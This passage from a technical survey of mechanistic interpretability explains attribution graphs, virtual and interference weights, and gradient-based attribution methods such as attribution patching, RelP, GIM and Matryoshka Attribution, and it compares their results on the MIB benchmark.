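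They then tested whether they could use weights and activations to explain a feature without reading the text that activates it. They picked a feature in a later layer and computed its main contributions on a hidden prompt. The de-embeddings of the contributing features pointed to a semicolon at the current token, a year just before it, a surname before that and an opening bracket further back. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". The prompt confirmed this, as it contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

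### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, apply the product to a whole model at once. For one prompt and one predicted token, they draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's token embeddings, the active features and the candidate outputs. An edge from a source s to a target t has the value

A = aₛ · w

where aₛ is the source's activation and w is the weight between the two nodes on that prompt.

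Attention and normalisation would normally prevent such a simple formula, because both depend on the activations. Attention heads set how much each earlier token contributes, and normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Ameisen and colleagues run the model once, record the attention patterns and normalisation factors, and keep them fixed while computing the edges. The value a feature receives is then a linear function of the activations of earlier nodes and, apart from any bias, equals the sum of the incoming edges. Each node therefore has the same completeness as a linear model.

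Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the paths, because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers. When they replaced every MLP in an 18-layer research model this way, it gave the same next token as the original about half the time, on tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. To make the graph match the original model exactly on the chosen prompt, they add error nodes for everything the transcoder misses. Nobody can interpret these nodes, and on an unusual prompt they can account for most of the graph.

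For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the research model gives "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph has two main paths. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. The other runs from "Michael Jordan" to basketball features, which also lower the score for "football". Suppressing either group of features strongly affected the output but had less effect on the other group, as expected if the paths run in parallel.

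Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour.

### Paths through attention

The weight on an edge is not always the same for every prompt. If the source reaches the target directly through the residual stream, its contribution is its activation times a fixed virtual weight. If it goes through an attention head, the contribution also depends on how strongly the head attends to the source's token:

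activation × fixed weight through the head × attention

If the activation is 2 and the fixed weight through the head is 3, an attention of 0.9 gives a contribution of 5.4, and an attention of 0.1 gives 0.6. An edge in the graph is the sum of the direct contribution and the contributions through all the heads, so the edge between the same two features can be very different on two prompts.

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information a head moved from a token but not why the head attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues show that this can leave out the most important step. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph attributes the answer to the earlier word "Sally" but does not explain why the model attended to that word. Similarly, when the model is given three possible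 years for the end of the Second World War and answers "B" for 1945, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the question but does not show how the model identified B as the right choice.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the method to explain attention. Before a head turns its attention scores into a pattern, each score is a sum of terms of the form

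a_q · a_k · w_qk

where a_q is the activation of a feature at the token that is looking for information, a_k is the activation of a feature at the token it might attend to, and w_qk is a fixed weight. Each term is again a weight times an activation, but with two activations instead of one.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only for these heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. For the multiple-choice question, they found heads that attend to tokens where a "correct answer" feature is active.

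In this extension, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer to track which head carried each contribution. But the contributions then pass through the original MLPs again, so they are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question. The method also explains each attention score separately, although a head's attention to one token depends on its scores for the others.

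### Do the edges predict interventions?

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by setting features to zero in the original model. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph, including indirect paths through other features, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Testing a single direct edge would show little, because with attention frozen, the intervention almost repeats the linear calculation that produced the edge. The graphs were less accurate across more layers. When they changed activations in both the model and its replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers.

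The difference between direct and indirect effects matters in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), which uses attribution graphs on Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model predicts "an" because it is about to write "accountant". The graph contains features for "accountant" that raise the score for "an".

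In examples where a model had correctly chosen "an", setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. In examples where the model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" more likely. But when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features to isolate the direct effects, zeroing had a smaller effect, and multiplying made the right article less likely as often as more likely. The "accountant" features work partly through other features that promote "a" or "an", so their direct weights to the output capture only part of their effect.

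### Interference weights

An attribution graph explains a model's output on one prompt. Virtual weights are the same for every prompt, but they are hard to use as a general map of the model because a large virtual weight may have no useful role.

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has features, so the features have to share them. Suppose three source features write to a stream with two dimensions, and each has one target feature that should respond to it. The best arrangement points the three decoders 120 degrees apart and gives each target an encoder in the same direction as its source's decoder. Each source then has a virtual weight of 1 to its own target, but also −0.5 to each of the other two targets.

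If only the first source is active, with an activation of 1, its own target receives 1 and the others receive −0.5, which their ReLUs block, so the unwanted weights have no effect. If the first two sources are both active, each of their targets receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what it should. This does little harm if the two features rarely occur together. But someone reading the weights sees a connection of −0.5 and may look for a reason the model would have learned it.

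Weights that are irrelevant or harmful in this way are called interference weights. To look for them, Ameisen and colleagues computed all the virtual weights of 1,000 features from the 18-layer model, then checked whether the connected features were ever active together on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. This suggests interference but does not prove it, because the features might be active together in other text. The test is even weaker evidence for negative weights, since a strong negative weight may be the reason the target is never active when the source is.

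One remedy is to look only at features active in a narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the features active on at least 10 of them. Most of the virtual weights between these features made sense. For example, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. This is strong evidence that virtual weights can describe real computation, but few tasks have inputs as easy to list as those of addition.

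### Correcting for co-activation

The other remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often the two features are active together. For a source i, a target j and a virtual weight V, expected residual attribution (ERA) is

ERA = E[aᵢ · 1(aⱼ > 0)] · V

where E is the average over a dataset and 1(aⱼ > 0) is 1 if the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the source's average direct contribution, counting only the tokens where the target is active. Dunefsky and colleagues had already computed the same quantity.

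Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active. This is target-weighted ERA, or TWERA:

TWERA = (E[aᵢ · aⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) · V

For example, take a dataset of ten tokens in which the target is active on two, with activations of 1 and 3. Three sources have these values:

| Source | Virtual weight | Activation on those two tokens | ERA | TWERA |
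|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 and 2 | 0.3 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 40 and 40 | 0.4 | 2 |

Source A has the largest virtual weight but is never active at the same time as the target, so both corrections remove it. One feature in the 18-layer model promotes names of games. Ranking its connections by TWERA removed many unrelated concepts and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for ultimate frisbee.

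Source C ranks first by both measures because its activations are so large, although its virtual weight is only a tenth of B's. Ameisen and colleagues found many real connections like this, with tiny virtual weights and high TWERA values. This is a drawback because TWERA can not only filter out interference but also produce a new ranking that depends mostly on the activations, and so on the dataset.

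Both corrections also miss inhibition. In the two-unit network at (2, 1), x₁ keeps h₂ off, so this example adds nothing to the ERA or TWERA of the connection between them. If a source always keeps its target off, both scores are zero.

### A model small enough to measure

Co-activation shows whether a weight could matter, but not whether it helps the model predict the next token. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured whether weights help prediction in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The transformer has no biases or normalisation, so every path is an exact product of matrices. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and passed the transcoder's errors along separately to keep the outputs the same.

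The model has 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 positions in its context, which makes 5,120 possible inputs. Connecting each input directly to the 4,096 possible outputs takes about 21 million virtual weights. Adding the weights into and out of the transcoder's features, and those through the four attention heads, brings the total to about 331 million. These weights can't all vary independently, because they come from much smaller matrices that share a residual stream of 256 numbers.

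For example, the training text contains the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The model still predicts "E" because other paths outweigh this one. No single path scores "E" highest. The attention path gives its highest score to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION", but "E" is the only continuation that all the paths score fairly highly.

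### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score every virtual weight by its effectiveness, an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, this is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · E[s² · p(1 − p)]

where s is the source's activation and p is the probability that the model gives to the token. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the token is almost impossible or almost certain, because changing its score then makes little difference.

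Suppose a weight of 3 leads to a token with probability 0.0001, and a weight of 1 leads to a token with probability 0.2. If s is 1, their effectiveness is about 0.00045 and 0.08 respectively, so the smaller weight is nearly 180 times as effective.

Turner and colleagues score weights that lead to a transcoder feature by recomputing the feature's activation without the weight, instead of using the activation's slope. This captures inhibition, which a gradient-based score misses because the slope is 0 when the feature is off.

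Effectiveness doesn't show whether a change is for the better. Helpfulness does: it is the average rise in the model's loss when one removes the weight. The loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, so a lower loss is better. For a weight that leads directly to an output token,

helpfulness = E[log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + s · w · c]

where c is 1 if that token really comes next and 0 if it doesn't. When a positive weight leads to a token that never comes next, c is always 0 and the logarithm is negative whenever the source is active. The weight can only be harmful, and this is the case for "IN" and "utions".

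It does little harm because its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". When the weights from "IN" are sorted by effectiveness, "T" comes first and "E" second, followed by other plausible endings in capitals.

Raw weights are misleading for some features but not for others. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights led to Chinese punctuation and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changed the list. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the largest weights led to Arabic tokens. Sorting by effectiveness moved these down the list, but some harmful weights remained among the helpful ones.

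Large weights can also cancel out. One feature is active on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Each position contributes both directly and through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel. The weights with the most effect are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention gives the feature similar input at line breaks and at other whitespace, and the negative weights keep it from activating at the other whitespace.

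### How many of the weights matter?

Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights from the whole model and measured the loss on new text:

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

(A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms. A rise of 0.01 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average.)

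Removing the same number of the smallest weights instead did far more damage, so a weight's size is a poor guide to how much its removal harms the model.

Helpfulness is much slower to compute, so Turner and colleagues measured it for a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% of the weights were helpful and 12.7% had no effect. If the sample is representative, about 158 million virtual weights are at least slightly helpful, over 50 times the number of parameters in the original model. Many of these effects are too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of millions of weights would still be clearly helpful.

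About 2.4% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample, and 13.6% would account for 99%. But even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the size of the original model. These estimates come from removing one weight at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect.

The harmful weights seem to do the model little damage, so interference is a bigger problem for someone trying to interpret the weights than for the model. In the sample, the helpful weights' effects add up to about 13 times those of the harmful ones, and the weights with the largest effects are overwhelmingly helpful.

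These figures might differ for larger models or after longer training. The loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some harmful weights. A model with more layers also has longer paths, and Turner and colleagues say their measurements do not scale well to the largest models. They suspect that a better way of ranking the weights would not make the map much smaller, because so many weights are helpful. They think it more promising to divide the model into different units, such as groups of tokens that play the same grammatical role.

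### Describing features from their weights

Virtual weights can still be useful if one treats them as suggestions and tests them. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use them to describe transcoder features automatically. Most such methods collect text that activates a feature and ask a language model what the examples have in common. Their method, WeightLens, needs neither the text nor the second model:

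1. It computes the feature's de-embedding and keeps the tokens whose scores stand far above the rest.
2. It finds earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to this one and adds the tokens from their descriptions.
3. It runs the model on each of these tokens alone and keeps only those that activate the feature.

A layer 20 feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "all" shows why the last two steps are necessary. The highest-scoring tokens in its de-embedding are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. But it has a very large virtual weight from a layer 18 feature, whose de-embedding correctly gives "All", "all" and "ALL". That layer 18 feature is also one of the two largest contributors in the attribution graph for "The team completed all".

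WeightLens found at least one confirmed token for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In the two newer models, it worked least well in the middle layers, where many features respond only to specific contexts. A single token cannot activate such a feature, so the third step can reject a real connection. For instance, a feature for code that draws graphs had a strong connection from a feature for "plots" and "plotted", but neither word alone activated the graph-drawing feature.

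Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a language model to judge descriptions of about 250 features per layer. WeightLens's descriptions were generally better than those based on activating text at identifying inputs that activate a feature. But they covered less of what activates it, probably because WeightLens misses responses that depend on context.

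## How well does gradient times activation find the components that cause an output?

Researchers have to train a transcoder before they can draw an attribution graph. They often start with the simpler task of finding which of the model's own components, such as attention heads and MLPs, cause a given output. To do this, they can change a component's activation and run the model again, or estimate the result with gradient times activation.

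### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ only in the detail of interest. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) pairs "City: Barcelona, Country:", which a model should complete with "Spain", with "City: Beijing, Country:", which it should complete with "China". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations, then reruns the Barcelona prompt with one component's activation replaced by its value from the Beijing prompt, and measures how far the log-probability of "Spain" falls. A large fall means the answer depended on the component's information about Barcelona.

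Replacing a component's activation with its value from another prompt avoids setting it to zero, a value it may never take. However, this measures only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. If both prompts ask for a country, a component that only represents that the answer should be a country has much the same activation on both, so swapping it changes the output little.

The drawback is that each component needs its own run of the model, which takes a lot of computation. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, for one prompt of 1,024 tokens.

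### The estimate

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with the first-order Taylor expansion. Let L be the output measure, a the component's activation on the prompt and a′ its activation on the contrasting prompt. The expansion then gives the fall in the output as

L(a) − L(a′) ≈ (a − a′) · ∂L/∂a

This is gradient times input with a component in place of the input feature and a′ as the baseline. If the activation is a list of numbers, one adds up the products. Two forward passes supply every activation and one backward pass supplies every gradient, however many components there are. (Kramár and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their estimates have the opposite sign.)

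The two-unit network shows where the estimate works and where it doesn't. The prompt is (2, 1) and the contrasting prompt is (1, 3). The inputs stand in for early components, and the hidden units stand in for late ones.

| Component | On the prompt | On the contrasting prompt | Gradient | Estimated fall | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| h₂ | 0 | 7 | 1 | −7 | −7 |
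| x₁ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

The estimates for h₁ and h₂ are exact because the output is their sum. The estimate for x₂ has the wrong sign. It predicts that the output will fall from 3 to 1, but raising x₂ to 3 opens the gate of h₂, and the output rises to 6.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for such errors in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked the components by attribution patching and by actual activation patching, then compared the ranks. Many components with large effects, often queries and keys, had very low estimates.

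A head's attention score is the product of a query from the attending token and a key from the token it might attend to. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. When one weight is close to 1, softmax is almost flat, so the gradient through it is close to zero.

Suppose an attention head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score is 8 points higher. The first token's attention weight is then 0.9997, and the slope of that weight with respect to the score is about 0.00034. If the contrasting prompt makes the scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5. Attribution patching predicts a fall of 8 × 0.00034, or about 0.003, but the actual fall is about 0.5.

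The fix recomputes the softmax exactly with the swapped query or key, then multiplies the change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes.

Cancellation is the other cause of missed components. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Estimating the indirect effect as −9.9 is a 10% error, but it reduces the estimated total to 0.1.

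To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues set the gradient through one layer to zero, recompute all the estimates, and repeat this for every layer. They then average the absolute values of the estimates. This takes one backward pass per layer. The method raised the estimates for three neurons that the plain estimate had badly underrated. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its low estimate must have had another cause.

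With both repairs, the method is called AtP*. Kramár and colleagues compared methods by how many forward passes each needed to find and confirm the components with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching components in random order and patching them in groups. The repairs usually improved it further. They tested only the ranking, so their results don't show whether the estimated effects are the right size.

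They recommend using the estimates as a filter and then actually patching the top-ranked components. This exposes components with inflated estimates but not those the filter missed. One can then patch random subsets of the remaining components to calculate a statistical limit on how large an effect the filter could have missed.

### Averaging the gradient

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at the prompt with an average over several points between the two prompts. One version blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and runs the model on each blend, which takes one pass per point. Another blends the activations inside the model, one layer at a time, which takes one pass per point for every layer.

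In the two-unit network, when both inputs change from (1, 3) to (2, 1), the scores correctly add up to the total change in output, 3 − 7 = −4, but they don't match the effects measured by changing each input alone. The score for x₂ is −3.75, close to its measured effect of −3, but the score for x₁ is −0.25, while its measured effect is 1.

### Changing the backward pass

Three other methods keep the single backward pass but change its rules. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, and RelP both adapt layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. GIM, short for Gradient Interaction Modifications, starts from the ordinary gradient. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, set out the rules as follows:

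| Step in the model | RelP | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | divisor held constant | divisor held constant | divisor held constant |
| SiLU or GELU activation | gate held constant | gate held constant | ordinary slope |
| Query × key | no gradient | gradient halved | gradient halved |
| Softmax | no gradient | ordinary slope | slope of a flatter softmax |
| Attention weight × value | weight held constant | gradient halved | gradient halved |
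| Product inside a gated MLP | gradient halved | gradient halved | gradient halved |

(A "value" is the information that a head copies from a token. GELU, like SiLU, multiplies its input by a soft gate.)

Normalisation can make scores based on the ordinary gradient misleading. It divides the residual stream by the stream's overall size, so doubling every number in the stream leaves the result unchanged. Just before the model's last normalisation step, gradient times activation therefore sums to almost exactly zero over the whole stream, even though the output depends entirely on the stream. Holding the divisor constant when computing the gradient removes this effect.

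Gradient times activation can count an activation's effect twice when the activation feeds into both factors of a product, and halving the score corrects for this. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an activation of 3 produces both a query of 4 × 3 = 12 and a key of 5 × 3 = 15. Their product is 180, so setting the activation to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, so gradient times activation gives 3 × 120 = 360, twice the true effect.

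But if the activation affected only the query, the ordinary estimate of 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 would already be right, and halving it would give 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is too coarse for components that contribute more to one factor than to the other.

### Agreement with real patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, measured how well the estimates match real interventions. Their prompts were of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In the contrasting prompts, the two names swapped roles. They patched each component on 100 pairs of prompts and computed the correlation between the measured and estimated effects. These are the results for four of their eight models:

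| Model | Residual stream: attribution patching | Residual stream: RelP | Attention: attribution patching | Attention: RelP | MLPs: attribution patching | MLPs: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

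RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across eight models. The gains were largest for MLPs and the residual stream. Plain attribution patching was already accurate for attention outputs in most models. Both methods were much less accurate on Qwen2 7B, the largest model in the test, so the near-perfect figures for GPT-2 may not hold for larger models.

The improvement has to come from changes to the rules for normalisation, smooth activation functions and gated products, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues changed only those rules in these experiments. They left the attention gradient unchanged, although their method also has a rule that removes it. For ReLUs, holding the gate constant gives the ordinary gradient, so RelP would still get x₂ wrong in the two-unit network.

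On a grammar task in which Pythia-70M chose between verb forms such as "like" and "likes", RelP found sets of sparse autoencoder features that reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found with integrated gradients. RelP used one backward pass instead of ten steps of integration.

### When a real intervention misses a cause

Matching activation patching is a sensible goal only if changing a component alone reveals its importance. Edin and colleagues describe a case in attention where it doesn't. Suppose a head gives two tokens attention weights of 0.5 each and a third token almost nothing, and the tokens' values are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If the first token's attention score is suppressed, softmax moves its weight to the second token, and the output is still 1. Only suppressing both scores brings the output to 0.

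Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. The gradient misses it for the same reason. For token j, the slope of the output with respect to the attention score is

sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where s is an attention weight and g is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. The first two tokens have the same g, so the term that compares them is zero. The term that compares the first token with the third is close to zero because the third has almost no weight.

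To fix this, GIM computes the slope as if the softmax were flatter, by dividing all the attention scores by 2. Weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. The third token counts for more, and the slope for the first is more than three times as large. The model's output stays the same because only the backward pass changes.

Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, suppressing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the summed effects of suppressing each alone, and GIM's slopes came closer to this joint effect than ordinary slopes did. Whether the joint effect is the right target depends on the question. GIM assumes that an upstream change would always affect all the competing scores, and Edin and colleagues admit that this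 may be false.

The flatter softmax also seems to be the least important of GIM's three changes. Edin and colleagues tested this on scores for input tokens by removing high-scoring tokens and measuring the effect on the answer. For Gemma 2 2B on yes-or-no questions, GIM scored 0.59, where higher is better. It scored 0.53 without the flatter softmax, 0.37 without the constant divisor and 0.09 without halving. Ordinary gradient times input also scored 0.09.

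### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same tasks. One part tests how well the methods find a circuit, the set of components or connections that a model relies on for a task. The tasks are completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, adding and subtracting, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. This part of the benchmark uses 12 of the possible combinations of model and task.

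Each method ranks the components. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1% and gives everything else its activation from the contrasting prompt, then repeats this for larger shares up to 100%. At each size, it measures how much the model still prefers the original answer to the contrasting one:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is the difference between the scores of the two answers before the model converts them into probabilities. If the difference is 4 for the whole model, −4 when nothing is kept and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 6/8 = 0.75.

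The main measure, the circuit performance ratio (CPR), is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. It can exceed 1 because a circuit without the components that promote the wrong answer can give the right answer a larger lead than the whole model does. A random ranking gets about 0.25, mostly because faithfulness must rise to 1 as the circuit grows from half the model to all of it. A second measure, circuit-model distance (CMD), is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises a circuit for doing better than the model as well as for doing worse.

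Edin and colleagues report average CPR for methods that rank connections between components. Attribution patching scored 0.93, integrated gradients scored 1.30 when blending activations and 1.56 when blending inputs, and GIM scored 2.13. On CMD, GIM did no better than integrated gradients. They suggest that GIM's advantage is in distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones, since the CMD test ranks connections by absolute score and so ignores that distinction.

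Real activation patching is not always the best method on this benchmark. For the Mary and John task, Mueller and colleagues found that patching each connection gave a CMD (0 is best) of 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen2.5, where attribution patching gave 0.15. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit and checked the rankings against it. On a scale where 1 is perfect, patching scored 0.28, a random ranking 0.44 and attribution patching 0.73.

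Part of the reason may be that patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. Patching also measures connections one at a time, while the benchmark removes many at once, and the connections' separate effects don't have to add up to their combined effect, just as with groups of inputs.

### Matryoshka Attribution

Matryoshka Attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, learns a ranking by practising on such removals. Each component has a score s, which starts at zero. Every training step goes as follows:

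1. Pick a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
2. Give each component a mask α = σ(s + c), where σ is the sigmoid and c is the constant that makes the masks add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component set to α times the value it computes plus (1 − α) times its value on the contrasting prompt.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the scores so that the model prefers the original answer more strongly.

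With scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. A larger budget raises every mask without changing their order, so larger circuits contain the smaller ones.

Because all the scores start at zero, all the masks are equal in the first step, and the gradient for each score is proportional to

(component's input times gradient) − (average over all components)

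Centring the products by subtracting their average doesn't change the components' ranking. For example, products of 5, 2 and −1 become 3, 0 and −3. The products differ from those in attribution patching because they come from a model whose components are already partway between the two prompts. With plain gradient descent, averaging this first step over all budgets gives a centred form of integrated gradients that gives the most weight to the middle of the path.

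Later steps go further, because the masks now reflect what the method has learned, and each component's gradient depends on which others are mostly present. Arora and colleagues compared methods that rank whole attention heads and MLPs, using the benchmark's validation data:

| Method | Average CPR |
|---|---|
| Input times gradient (attribution patching) | 0.46 |
| RelP with attention weights held constant | 0.72 |
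| RelP with the ordinary attention gradient | 0.85 |
| Real patching, one component at a time | 1.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| GIM | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka Attribution without learning | 1.33 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 |

(The figure for real patching is the mean of the 12 results in the paper, which gives no average for it.)

On the Mary and John task, input times gradient scored 0.25 on three of the four models, no better than a random ranking. RelP also scored 0.25 on GPT-2 when attention weights were held constant. It scored 1.41 with the ordinary attention gradient, the setting in which its estimates had closely matched real patching. AttnLRP and GIM beat real patching on average, even though they started out as approximations that take less compute.

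The methods disagree mainly about MLPs. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads similarly to Matryoshka Attribution but ranked MLPs differently. This is consistent with the low correlations for MLPs in GPT-2.

For connections between components, Matryoshka Attribution took first place on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses secret test data. Its average score was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and it led on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because a circuit made of connections can be much more selective than one made of whole components.

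This large lead is partly due to how CPR works. Matryoshka Attribution trains on the same difference between answers that CPR measures, and CPR has no upper limit. On the validation data for GPT-2 and the Mary and John task, Matryoshka Attribution scored 10.6, so its circuits preferred the right answer about ten times as strongly as the whole model did, averaged over circuit sizes. By the definition of CMD, those circuits are at least 9.5 away from the model, so although they are very good at producing the answer, they don't reproduce the strength of the model's preference for it.

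Arora and colleagues also criticise CPR for giving most of its weight to large circuits. They propose a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit still prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. By that measure, Matryoshka Attribution's lead over integrated gradients was far smaller, and for some kinds of component it was slightly behind.

Some evidence suggests that the rankings capture more than the training objective. Rankings learned on one task often worked on related ones. For example, the rankings for subtraction, addition and calculations with months all placed the same two attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B near the top. Earlier work on arithmetic had already identified these heads.

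Matryoshka Attribution needs 500 training steps to rank components and 5,000 to rank connections, which is practical for models of this size. But it learns one ranking for a whole task. Explaining why a model gave one particular answer still requires a method that can score the components for a single pair of prompts, as attribution patching does.
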